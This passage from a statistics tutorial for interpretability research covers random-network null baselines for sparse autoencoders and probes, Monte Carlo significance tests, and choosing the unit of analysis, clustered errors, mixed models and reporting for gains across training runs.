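- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never has the same vector twice

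They scored 100 random features from each SAE by fuzzing, the task with marked tokens. The scores for trained and randomised networks were often similar, while the noise control stayed near chance. The first version of the paper stated the similarity as a general finding, but the 2026 revision limits it to "many settings".

Trained and random networks could still differ slightly despite their similar scores. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented value), the 95% interval for the difference between two SAEs' mean scores extends about 0.04 either way. Heap and colleagues also measured variation between seeds only for the smallest model. But the pattern recurred across model sizes and layers, so a large advantage for trained networks on this metric is unlikely.

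The metric also missed other differences. On Pythia-1B, very small SAEs with only four active features per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs but had similar interpretability scores.

### Simple features and contrary findings

The features themselves were less alike than their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

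H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its most strongly activating texts. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised networks it stayed low.

One feature from a randomised Pythia-6.9B responds to the token "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Features that respond to a single token like this are usually easy to describe and check, so they tend to score well. In the randomised networks, features that covered more tokens generally scored worse. The trained network also had features that covered many tokens and still scored well, but the average score doesn't show this difference.

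Some earlier work found a gap between trained and random networks. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX documents, and the team could not make sense of them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the tokens alone provide, but based this on inspecting the features rather than on scores. Heap and colleagues also discuss contrary findings from small Pythia models and from networks trained on chess.

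They reply that text already has a sparse structure, which random networks may preserve. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few active features out of many, so that x = Dz + ε, where z lists the feature strengths (mostly zero), the columns of D are the features' directions and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

W changes the directions of the features, but the same few are active. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore still find them, even though W is untrained.

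Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks. The outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were plain noise, which suggests random networks may also create some sparse structure. Heap and colleagues did not establish which explanation matters more in language models.

The contrary findings fit this account reasonably well. Random weights can preserve information about single tokens, but usually not information that a network has to compute. In chess, the piece on a given square depends on the earlier moves, so a single token often does not reveal it. A score that rewards single-token features is therefore a poor test of whether a language model has learned anything more abstract.

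### What a correction removes and what it leaves

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to interpretability methods in general. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment described in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling.

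The analysis compared the scanner's signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 small volumes called voxels. Sixteen voxels were significant at p < 0.001. With so many tests, this threshold allows about eight false positives on average. After a correction for multiple comparisons, no voxel was significant, even when the researchers relaxed the error rate to 25%. The mistake was common at the time. In a later version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 67 of them had not reported corrected results.

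The interpretability version of the experiment used a BERT language model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they extracted the principal components (the directions along which the sentences vary most) and correlated them with the labels. Several correlations had p < 0.05, as if the random network had components for sentiment.

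With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 gives p < 0.05. If the researchers had tested, say, ten components at each of 12 layers, chance alone would have produced about six such results. They deliberately did not correct these p-values, and they expect that a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction would remove the findings.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and it beat guessing on sentences it hadn't been trained on. A correction helps much less here, because the result need not be a chance finding. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and even a random network passes on some information about the words in a sentence. The probe can detect a real pattern in the text, but it doesn't show that the network has learned about sentiment. Using more reviews would further shrink the p-value against guessing, but the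 claim that the network understands sentiment would still be false.

### A Monte Carlo test against null models

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to replace chance with a set of null models. The test has four steps:

1. Choose an explanation score and a type of null model.
2. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record its score, T_obs.
3. Create B null models with different random seeds and apply the whole method to each of them, including any training of probes or SAEs.
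4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the trained network, just as a label permutation test for concept vectors should count the real labelling. If the trained network were just another draw from the null models, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks. With B = 20, its chance of ranking first would be 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest p-value that 20 null models can give. If one of them matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

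Twenty null models are therefore just enough for one test at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for m tests, significance requires at least 20m − 1 null models, which is 239 if each of the 12 layers of a standard BERT is tested separately. Taking each network's highest score over all the layers and running a single test on those maxima needs fewer null models.

Scoring more examples can't make up for having too few null models. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of Earth system models, compares a trained model with five randomised ones. The random models' explanations resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's, as one would hope. The significance tests pair the results for 50 predictions, so they support a claim about these particular networks. A Monte Carlo test with five null models could not give a p-value below 1/6, however many predictions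 the researchers explained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, with 100 null models each time:

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of a trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks. At the 5% level, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well at each layer.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks.
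- For the locations of places, the researchers used Pythia-160M and kept its trained embeddings in the null models. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the last random layer, while the trained layers improved slightly on the null models and were significantly better by the end.

The sentiment result does not rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment. Each probe had only about 900 training sentences for the 768 activations of a standard BERT, so noise may have hidden a real difference. BERT's advantage over random networks also grew in later layers, though it never became statistically significant.

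The places result needs the same caution as Cohen's d. At the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the null mean, but the standard deviation here is the spread of scores across random networks, which may be very small.

All of these tests concern a single trained network, so adding null models does not turn them into evidence about a training method.

The test takes little compute for probes but a lot for SAEs, because each null model needs its own SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one SAE took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, 20 null models would take about 240 hours for one layer of one language model.

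### Choosing the null model

A significant result only rules out the null model that the researchers chose. The table lists the main options:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the embeddings learned | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
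| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Do individual neurons matter, or would other directions do as well? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Do the activations carry any information about the labels? |
| Partly trained network | Whatever it learned up to that point | Did the structure appear later in training? |

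The wrong null can make the test useless. For example, applying the same rotation to all the activations does not change what a standard linear probe can predict, because the probe's weights can rotate with them. Every null score would then equal the trained network's score, and p would be 1. Rotation is a sensible null for a claim that single neurons represent concepts, though, because it mixes the neurons together without removing any information.

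Shuffled labels would not reveal the problem with the film reviews. A probe trained on shuffled labels can only guess, so a probe on the random BERT could easily beat it by using the words in the reviews. A related check retrains the whole network on shuffled labels to show whether an explanation depends on what the network learned from the real ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both this check and the random-weights check necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task.

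How the network is randomised also matters, because training changes the size of its weights. A network with its original starting weights can therefore differ from the trained one for reasons unrelated to any concept. For this reason, Heap and colleagues kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix when randomising the network. On several measures, the resulting networks were closer to the trained ones than networks with the original starting weights were.

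Researchers can also randomise the explanation method instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on an ordinary trained language model but fixed some of their parts at random values or kept them close to those values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This suggests that the score depends little on what an SAE has learned, but the interpretability scores come from single runs, and the restricted SAEs could still learn a lot. In one version, each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows up to 36% of its squared length to lie outside the starting direction. Paulo and colleagues used a stricter baseline, an SAE with a random encoder and a decoder copied from it.

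Finally, researchers can build a null baseline by permuting or randomising the explanations themselves, to check whether a metric responds to their content. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures how well explanations can reproduce a model's outputs. Permuted or randomised explanations reproduced them less accurately than always predicting the model's average output. The metric therefore responds to the content of explanations, but this check doesn't show whether that content reflects anything the model learned.

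### Objections and exclusions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all clear it. In its simplest example, a network has an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B that both copy X, and an output that is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output still equals X, so A appears to explain the network. Switching off A gives the same evidence for B. To tell the explanations apart, the researcher can set A to 1 while X is 0. The output is then 1, but an explanation based only on B predicts 0.

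The paper considers five objections to its statistical approach:

- **Better methods will solve the problem.** The reply is that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are themselves statistical remedies.
- **A network implements one true algorithm, and the task is to find it.** Even so, researchers need evidence that singles out this algorithm from the alternatives.
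- **Scientists can choose the simplest explanation.** This often helps, but in the example above A and B are equally simple.
- **Explanations are just descriptive statistics of a model,** as Bordt and colleagues argue. The paper accepts this for claims about what a model does on ordinary inputs, but not for claims about what would happen if someone changed one of its parts.
- **Only practical usefulness matters.** A test of usefulness also needs a baseline and a measure of uncertainty.

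The first objection is partly right. Heap and colleagues used an entropy measure to find a difference that the average interpretability score had missed, and a significance test on the average would have missed it too. But they had a reason to look for a better measure only because they had compared trained networks with random ones.

The paper's framework excludes exploratory research, studies of how usable explanations are for people, and systems that researchers can't represent as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs. Excluding exploratory research is reasonable if a paper presents its findings as hypotheses, but readers may easily take a striking feature from a trained network as evidence of learning. Usability studies make claims about people rather than networks, so they need a different baseline, such as placebo explanations like those in the second fraud study.

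## How to analyse and report a gain across conditions

In most of the seven cases, the test counted something that researchers can collect in bulk, while the claim was about something scarcer.

| Case | Claim | Unit counted | Unit the claim needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept sensitivity (Kim and colleagues) | The network uses a concept | Run with new random images, often 500 | Set of concept images | Several concept sets, or a permutation test that retrains the concept vector |
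| Fraud analysts (Jesus and colleagues) | A score or explanation changes analysts' accuracy | Decision, about 200 to 300 per condition | Analyst, of whom there were 3 | One difference per analyst, more analysts, conditions in random order |
| Gated SAEs (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | Gated features are at least as interpretable | Matched pair of labels, 171 | Both feature and rater | Ordinal model with random effects for both |
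| Scores from language models (van der Ben and colleagues) | The pipeline matters more than the architecture | Feature, about 250 | Trained SAE and draw of example texts | Several trainings and draws, compared on mean scores |
| Vision models (Cedro and Chlebus) | Larger models are not easier to explain | Image score, 600 per model | Training run, or model for claims about size | Run means and a family of tests fixed in advance |
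| Hate speech (Muscato and colleagues) | Softer labels improve explanations | Configuration, about 10 | Training run | Repeated trainings, with an interval for every planned comparison |
| Random networks (Heap and colleagues) | A high score shows learned structure | Feature, 100 per SAE | Network | A set of null models analysed in the same way |

Researchers can avoid most of these problems if they state the claim, name the unit, list the sources of variation, fix the family of tests and plan the sample before they compute a p-value.

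### Stating the claim and naming the unit

Suppose a team trains five SAEs with a new method and five with the standard one, all on the same language model, and computes detection scores for 200 random features from each SAE. The new method averages 0.73 and the standard one 0.70, a gain of 0.03. Scores vary between features within a run with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. These numbers are invented.

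A usable claim specifies the score, the change and the population. Here, the claim could be "on this language model, the new method trains SAEs whose features have higher detection scores". The team should also decide how large a gain would matter in practice. We assume the team chooses 0.02.

A good way to find the unit is to ask what a sceptic would have to repeat to check the claim. Here the claim is about the training method, so the sceptic would have to train new SAEs, and the unit is the training run. Scoring another 200 features from the same ten SAEs would not be enough. *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts* (2026), for example, names the seed as the unit of independent replication, averages its cross-validation scores within each of ten seeds and tests the ten pairs of averages.

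If the team only wanted to choose between two finished SAEs, features would be the right unit of analysis and one run of each method would be enough.

### Listing the sources of variation

The gain could come out differently with other training runs, features, example texts, explainer models or scorer models, or if the same scorer judged the same features again. For each source, the team can vary it and include it in the analysis, or hold it fixed and limit the claim accordingly. With R runs per method and M features per run, the two sources in the example contribute

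Var(gain) = 2σ_run²/R + 2σ_feature²/(RM) = 0.000160 + 0.000045

Runs account for 78% of the variance, even though their standard deviation is less than a seventh of the features', because the team can average over 1,000 features per method but only five runs.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a similar split for language models that answer test questions. If A is a model's score on question x, then

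Var(A) = Var_x(E[A | x]) + E_x(Var[A | x])

Data noise, Var_x(E[A | x]), arises because another sample of questions would be easier or harder. Prediction noise, E_x(Var[A | x]), arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

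Researchers can detect much smaller differences between models if they average repeated answers to each question and pair the models' scores by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a difference between two models typically has to reach about 12 percentage points to be significant with one answer per question and no pairing. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

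For explanation scores, data noise comes from the choice of features, and prediction noise comes from a scorer that judges the same feature differently each time. Averaging repeated judgements would hardly help in the SAE example. If scorer noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 is part of the 0.15, scoring every feature five times would raise the t-value of the correct test only from 2.10 to 2.18, because most of the uncertainty comes from the training runs. Wang notes that researchers could measure noise from training seeds by retraining, but Wang's main results compare finished models.

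Wang also warns against trusting a gap between two training curves just because it persists. Suppose two models have each seen about half of the test questions, chosen at random, during training and can answer only those. By luck, one has seen 5% more. Once the curves level off, its curve will stay above the other, but this advantage would disappear on new questions.

### Fixing the tests and planning the sample

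Before scoring any features, the team should write down one primary comparison, the difference in detection scores at one layer. It should also list simulation scores and other layers as secondary outcomes and plan to apply a Holm correction to them.

To plan the number of runs, we can adapt the sample-size formula in Miller, which was written for questions with several answers each. For runs with M features each, the required number of runs per method is

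R = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² (σ_run² + σ_feature²/M) / δ²

δ is the gain to detect, and the z-values are 1.96 for a 5% test and 0.84 for 80% power. For δ = 0.03, R is 8.9. The formula assumes a normal distribution, and allowing for the wider t-distribution raises this to 10 runs. To detect a gain of 0.02, the smallest that matters, the team needs about 21 runs. With five runs, the test has about 45% power to detect a gain of 0.03 and 23% for 0.02.

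If each training run costs c_run and each feature score costs c_feature, the most precise design for a given budget has

M = (σ_feature/σ_run) × √(c_run/c_feature)

features per run. The ratio of standard deviations is 7.5 here. If training an SAE costs as much as scoring 700 features, the best M is about 200, so the team's choice was sensible. Its problem is the number of runs.

Both formulas need an estimate of σ_run, which few papers publish. The easiest way to get one is from earlier results. Qiu tested how well such estimates predict the extra uncertainty from drawing coding tasks from only a few repositories. Predictions based on three earlier systems had a median error of about 1% for a typical new system, although individual predictions were often off by 10% or more. For maths problems made from templates, estimates from pilots with 15 to 24 source questions were mostly within 16%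 of the true value, but estimates from pilots with six could be 38% too low.

A lab that has already trained the standard SAE several times can therefore use those runs as a pilot. However, the new method may vary more between runs than the old one. Qiu similarly cautions that such estimates are specific to a particular model and benchmark. A standard deviation estimated from five runs of each of two methods is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. It makes sense to plan for a somewhat larger standard deviation than the pilot estimate.

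### Averaging to one score per run

The simplest correct analysis is to average the scores of the 200 features in each run and do a t-test on the ten averages. Each average has a variance of 0.02² + 0.15²/200 = 0.00051, so the standard error of the gain is √(2 × 0.00051/5) = 0.0143, and t = 0.03/0.0143 = 2.1. The table compares this with the pooled test and with two larger studies, assuming the gain and the standard deviations stay the same.

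| Analysis | t | Degrees of freedom | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features pooled, 1,000 per method | 4.4 | 1,998 | 0.00001 | 0.017 to 0.043 |
| Run means, 5 runs of 200 features | 2.1 | 8 | 0.07 | −0.003 to 0.063 |
| Run means, 5 runs of 2,000 features | 2.3 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.000 to 0.060 |
| Run means, 10 runs of 200 features | 3.0 | 18 | 0.008 | 0.009 to 0.051 |

The pooled test makes weak evidence look very strong. If the two methods were equally good, the test would still give a significant result about 35% of the time. The intraclass correlation is less than 0.02, but with 200 features per run it gives a design effect of 4.5.

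With five runs per method, even unlimited features could not raise t above 2.4.

Averaging within each run is enough when each run uses only one method and all runs have about the same number of features. Non-normality is rarely a problem for run averages, unless some training runs fail badly.

A team that doubts normality can use a permutation test, but it has to shuffle whole runs. Riezler and Hagmann, in a 2022 tutorial on significance testing for machine learning, describe a common version that randomly swaps the two systems' outputs on each test item, and note that it is designed for one pair of systems on one test set. In the SAE example, the team would instead shuffle the method labels among the ten runs. The labels can be assigned in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

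### Paired differences

Pairing helps when the design links particular runs of the two methods. For example, the team could train five copies of the language model and apply both SAE methods to each copy. It would then compute one difference per copy and run a paired t-test on the five differences. (This would also change the claim, since the results would generalise to new trainings of the language model.)

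If the paired run averages have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.0143 to 0.0101 and t rises to 3.0. But the degrees of freedom fall from 8 to 4, so the critical value rises from 2.31 to 2.78. The result is p = 0.04, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.058. With five pairs, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.31, but with many pairs, almost any positive correlation is enough.

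Two runs form a natural pair only if they share something that affects the score, such as the underlying model or the order of the training data. Using seed 1 for both is not enough if the methods use their random numbers differently. The team should decide on pairing in advance, since running both the paired and unpaired tests and choosing the lower p-value raises the false positive rate.

### Clustered standard errors

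Clustered standard errors keep all the individual scores and correct the uncertainty afterwards. Miller gives this formula for the mean of n scores, where s_ic is score i in cluster c and s̄ is the overall mean:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over all pairs of scores from the same cluster. If a run scores above average, the products within it are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a run are unrelated, the products cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

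In the example, the clusters are runs and the formula applies to each method separately. It raises the standard error of a method's mean from 0.0048 to about 0.0091. The standard error of the difference between the methods is √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 0.0128. Miller's 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from 0.005 to 0.055 and excludes zero, whereas the interval from the t-test on run averages includes zero.

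The two results differ partly because, with equal clusters, the formula gives the standard error of the run averages multiplied by √((R − 1)/R), which is 0.89 for five runs. The multiplier 1.96 also does not account for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from so few runs. Together, these raise the false positive rate to about 12% with five runs per method. The rate would be about 6% with 20 runs, and the problem is negligible in Miller's examples, which have 250 clusters or more. With five runs, dividing the standard error by 0.89 and using the t-distribution with 8 degrees of freedom gives exactly the same result as the t-test on averages.

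Clustered standard errors are most useful when there are dozens of clusters of different sizes, such as users who each rated a different number of explanations. When conditions share clusters, Miller computes clustered standard errors on the differences between paired scores.

A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, is still unreliable when there are too few clusters. In Qiu's experiments with 100 maths problems, nominal 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For coding tasks, this coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one. Widening ordinary intervals using an intraclass correlation from earlier data worked better for average accuracy, with coverage between 93% and 98% in both benchmarks. It did not work for the chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts, where coverage fell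 as low as 76%.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes the runs and features explicitly. For feature j in run i,

score_ij = β₀ + β₁ · new_i + u_i + e_ij

where new_i is 1 for the new method and 0 for the standard one. β₀ is the standard method's mean and β₁ is the gain. The random effect u_i is the deviation of run i, with standard deviation σ_run, and e_ij is the deviation of one feature within its run, with standard deviation σ_feature.

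With equal numbers of features, this model normally gives the same gain, standard error and t-value as the run averages. It becomes worthwhile when the design is less tidy. If the team scores each feature on several draws of example texts, and both methods use the same draws, the model for draw k becomes

score_ijk = β₀ + β₁ · new_i + u_i + f_ij + d_k + g_k · new_i + e_ijk

where f_ij is the deviation of one feature, d_k is the shift that a draw causes in both methods, and g_k is the extra advantage that it gives the new method. Like raters' preferences for one method, g_k does not cancel out of the gain, so the model has to include it.

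A mixed-effects model accounts only for the groups that the researcher includes. Without u_i, the first model is the pooled test, with t = 4.4. The same thing happens if the software estimates σ_run as zero. This would be rare in the example, but with 20 features per run instead of 200, it would happen about a third of the time. Researchers should therefore check the estimated variance and compare the result with the test on run averages.

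Riezler and Hagmann recommend testing β₁ by comparing the likelihood of the data under two models, one with β₁ and one without. Software usually converts this likelihood ratio to a p-value with a chi-square distribution, which is accurate only in large samples. For the ten SAEs, this would give p = 0.04, whereas methods that adjust the degrees of freedom, such as Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger, give 8 degrees of freedom and p = 0.07.

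Riezler and Hagmann also show that a significant gain can disappear when the analysis includes variation in training. They compared a translation system with two versions fine-tuned on human feedback, using three seeds. On very long sentences, both versions beat the original with p < 0.001. They then trained each version with 768 combinations of seed, learning rate and dropout settings, and no difference remained significant. The original gains may still be real, because many of the 768 combinations may be ones that nobody would choose after tuning. A paper should therefore state whether it tests if the fine-tuned system is better at its chosen settings or better on average over the grid.

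### Intervals for small samples

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated gain relies on a normal approximation. With five runs per method, this interval around the difference in run averages contains the true gain only about 91% of the time, rather than 95%. Using the t-distribution instead corrects this when the averages are roughly normal, but right-or-wrong scores need other methods.

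For example, if 18 of 20 people decide correctly with explanations, the normal interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand, is almost the same.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated right-or-wrong scores for three more complicated designs: grouped questions, two models answering different questions, and two models answering the same questions. When samples were small, normal-approximation intervals again contained the true value too rarely in all three designs, and Miller's clustered version did not fix this for grouped questions. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. For grouped questions, only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

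The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian methods because the main simulations drew the true accuracies from the prior that the Bayesian analysis used, which makes its average coverage correct by design. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other distributions of accuracies and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. The advice to avoid normal intervals for small sets of right-or-wrong scores is well supported, but it is not a reason to avoid a t-test on run averages, which uses wider intervals and nearly continuous scores.

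### Three conditions

Suppose the team adds a third condition, the new method without its main component, and trains ten SAEs per condition. The average scores are 0.70 for the standard method, 0.73 for the new method and 0.705 for the reduced version. An ANOVA on the 30 per-run averages gives F = 5.0 with 2 and 27 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.014. The three methods are therefore probably not all equal, but the team's claims are more specific.

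A planned contrast tests a specific claim by giving each condition a weight cⱼ, with weights that add up to zero:

L = Σ cⱼ x̄ⱼ, with SE = s √(Σ cⱼ²/Rⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the average of the Rⱼ runs in condition j, and s is the standard deviation of run averages within conditions, pooled over all three. With the order standard, new, reduced, the team plans two contrasts:

| Claim | Weights | Gain | 95% interval | p | p after Holm |
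|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new method beats the standard one | −1, 1, 0 | 0.030 | 0.009 to 0.051 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| The main component contributes to the score | 0, 1, −1 | 0.025 | 0.004 to 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The team doesn't need a significant ANOVA before it tests these contrasts, as long as it chose them in advance and corrects for testing both. If the conditions have a natural order, such as three levels of sparsity, the team can use the weights −1, 0, 1 to test for a steady trend.

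Testing whether the new method helps more on one language model than on another requires a contrast of four conditions, with weights 1, −1, −1, 1. This contrast has twice the variance of a simple difference between two conditions, so detecting an effect of a given size takes about twice as many runs per condition.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) follows a similar plan with rank-based tests. It compares three ways of prompting a language model to grade replies to hateful messages: a plain instruction, an instruction with examples, and a request to reason step by step. After a Friedman test of all three prompts, it compares each of the other two only with the plain one. It computes confidence intervals by resampling the hateful messages, each with all its replies. The tests, however, pair scores by model and quality dimension, so several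 pairs come from the same model and are unlikely to be independent.

### Thresholds, intervals and priors

Statisticians disagree about whether papers should call results significant at all. Wang favours a threshold and regards 0.05 as a reasonable convention. A threshold fixed in advance limits how often researchers announce a false gain and makes a disappointing result harder to reinterpret. Corrections for multiple tests also rely on a threshold.

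With a significance threshold, a small change in the evidence can reverse the conclusion. In the SAE example, going from 200 to 2,000 features per run lowers p from 0.07 to 0.047, although the interval barely changes. Wang also points out that a tiny but consistent improvement becomes significant with enough data, so researchers need a separate standard for how large a gain should be.

Intervals make that standard easy to apply. The five-run interval, from −0.003 to 0.063, includes both no gain and gains well above the 0.02 the team cares about. The ten-run interval, from 0.009 to 0.051, makes a gain very likely but leaves open whether it reaches 0.02. Intervals don't correct for the wrong unit of analysis. A test and its matching interval share the same assumptions, as Bowyer and colleagues note, so the pooled interval of 0.017 to 0.043 is as misleading as its p-value.

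Reporting the interval and the exact p-value for a planned comparison satisfies most people on both sides. A p-value just below 0.05 still deserves caution. When studies have 80% power, about three quarters of their significant results have p below 0.01, so a paper whose main results all fall between 0.01 and 0.05 is a little suspicious.

Whether an analysis is frequentist or Bayesian often matters less than its unit of analysis. With very vague priors, a Bayesian analysis of the ten run averages gives the same interval as the t-test. Unlike the t-test, it also supports direct probability statements about the gain, such as a 97% probability that it is positive and a 75% probability that it exceeds 0.02.

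Priors have more influence when there are few runs. Suppose the team expects most new methods to make little difference and uses a normal prior for the gain with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The estimated gain then shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.02. The probability of any gain hardly changes and is now 96%, but the probability of a gain above 0.02 falls to about 50%. Critics say such priors let researchers build their opinions into the results. Supporters reply that small studies tend to exaggerate gains and that a sceptical prior counteracts this. Publishing the results under both priors lets readers judge how much they depend on the choice of prior.

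*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* reviews the statistical options for language models and concludes that suitable frequentist and Bayesian tools already exist, but researchers use them unevenly. A t-test is easier to check when simply comparing run averages. A Bayesian model is more attractive for small, grouped sets of right-or-wrong scores.

### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose two aids for autointerpretability scores. Their Minimum Reporting Checklist asks for the corpus, the way of selecting example texts, the number of draws, the explainer model and at least one measure of stability. Their Stability Check repeats the scoring while changing one part of the pipeline, by default the draw. It has two thresholds:

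- The intraclass correlation of the features' scores should be at least 0.5.
- The overlap between the lists of top features should be at least twice what chance would produce.

They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two random lists of k features out of N, it is about k/(2N − k).

The overlap threshold is lenient for short lists. With N = 250 and k = 10, two lists that share a single feature have an overlap of 1/19, or 2.6 times the chance value, but two random lists share at least one feature about a third of the time. Researchers should average over several pairs of draws or use longer lists.

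Both thresholds concern the scores of individual features. For a comparison of two methods, it is more important that the gain itself stays similar from draw to draw. The checklist also omits the scorer model and does not ask about training runs. A fuller list for a gain across conditions would include:

- the claim, the primary score and the smallest gain that matters
- the unit of analysis, with the number of units per condition and the number of scores per unit
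- what the conditions shared, such as features, raters, seeds or test data
- the corpus, the choice of example texts, the number of draws, and the explainer and scorer models with their versions
- the mean of each condition, the raw gain and its 95% interval, with the standard deviations between and within units
- the test, its degrees of freedom and the exact p-value
- the number of planned and unplanned tests and the correction used
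- the gain under at least one change to the pipeline, and the Stability Check if the paper selects individual features
- a null baseline if the paper claims that the features reflect learning
- the scores for every unit, so that readers can repeat the analysis

For the original five-run study, the results paragraph could read as follows. The results for further draws are invented too.

> We trained five SAEs with each method on one language model and scored 200 random features per SAE. We used the training run as the unit of analysis. Mean detection scores were 0.73 for the new method and 0.70 for the standard method, a gain of 0.030 (95% interval −0.003 to 0.063; t = 2.1 with 8 degrees of freedom, p = 0.07). The standard deviation was 0.023 between run averages and 0.15 between features within a run. This was our only primary comparison. Two further draws of example texts gave gains of 0.026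 and 0.033. The results are compatible with no gain and with gains well above 0.02, the smallest we consider useful. Detecting a gain of 0.02 with 80% power would take about 21 runs per method. We did not train SAEs on randomised networks, so we can't say how much of either score reflects what the language model learned.
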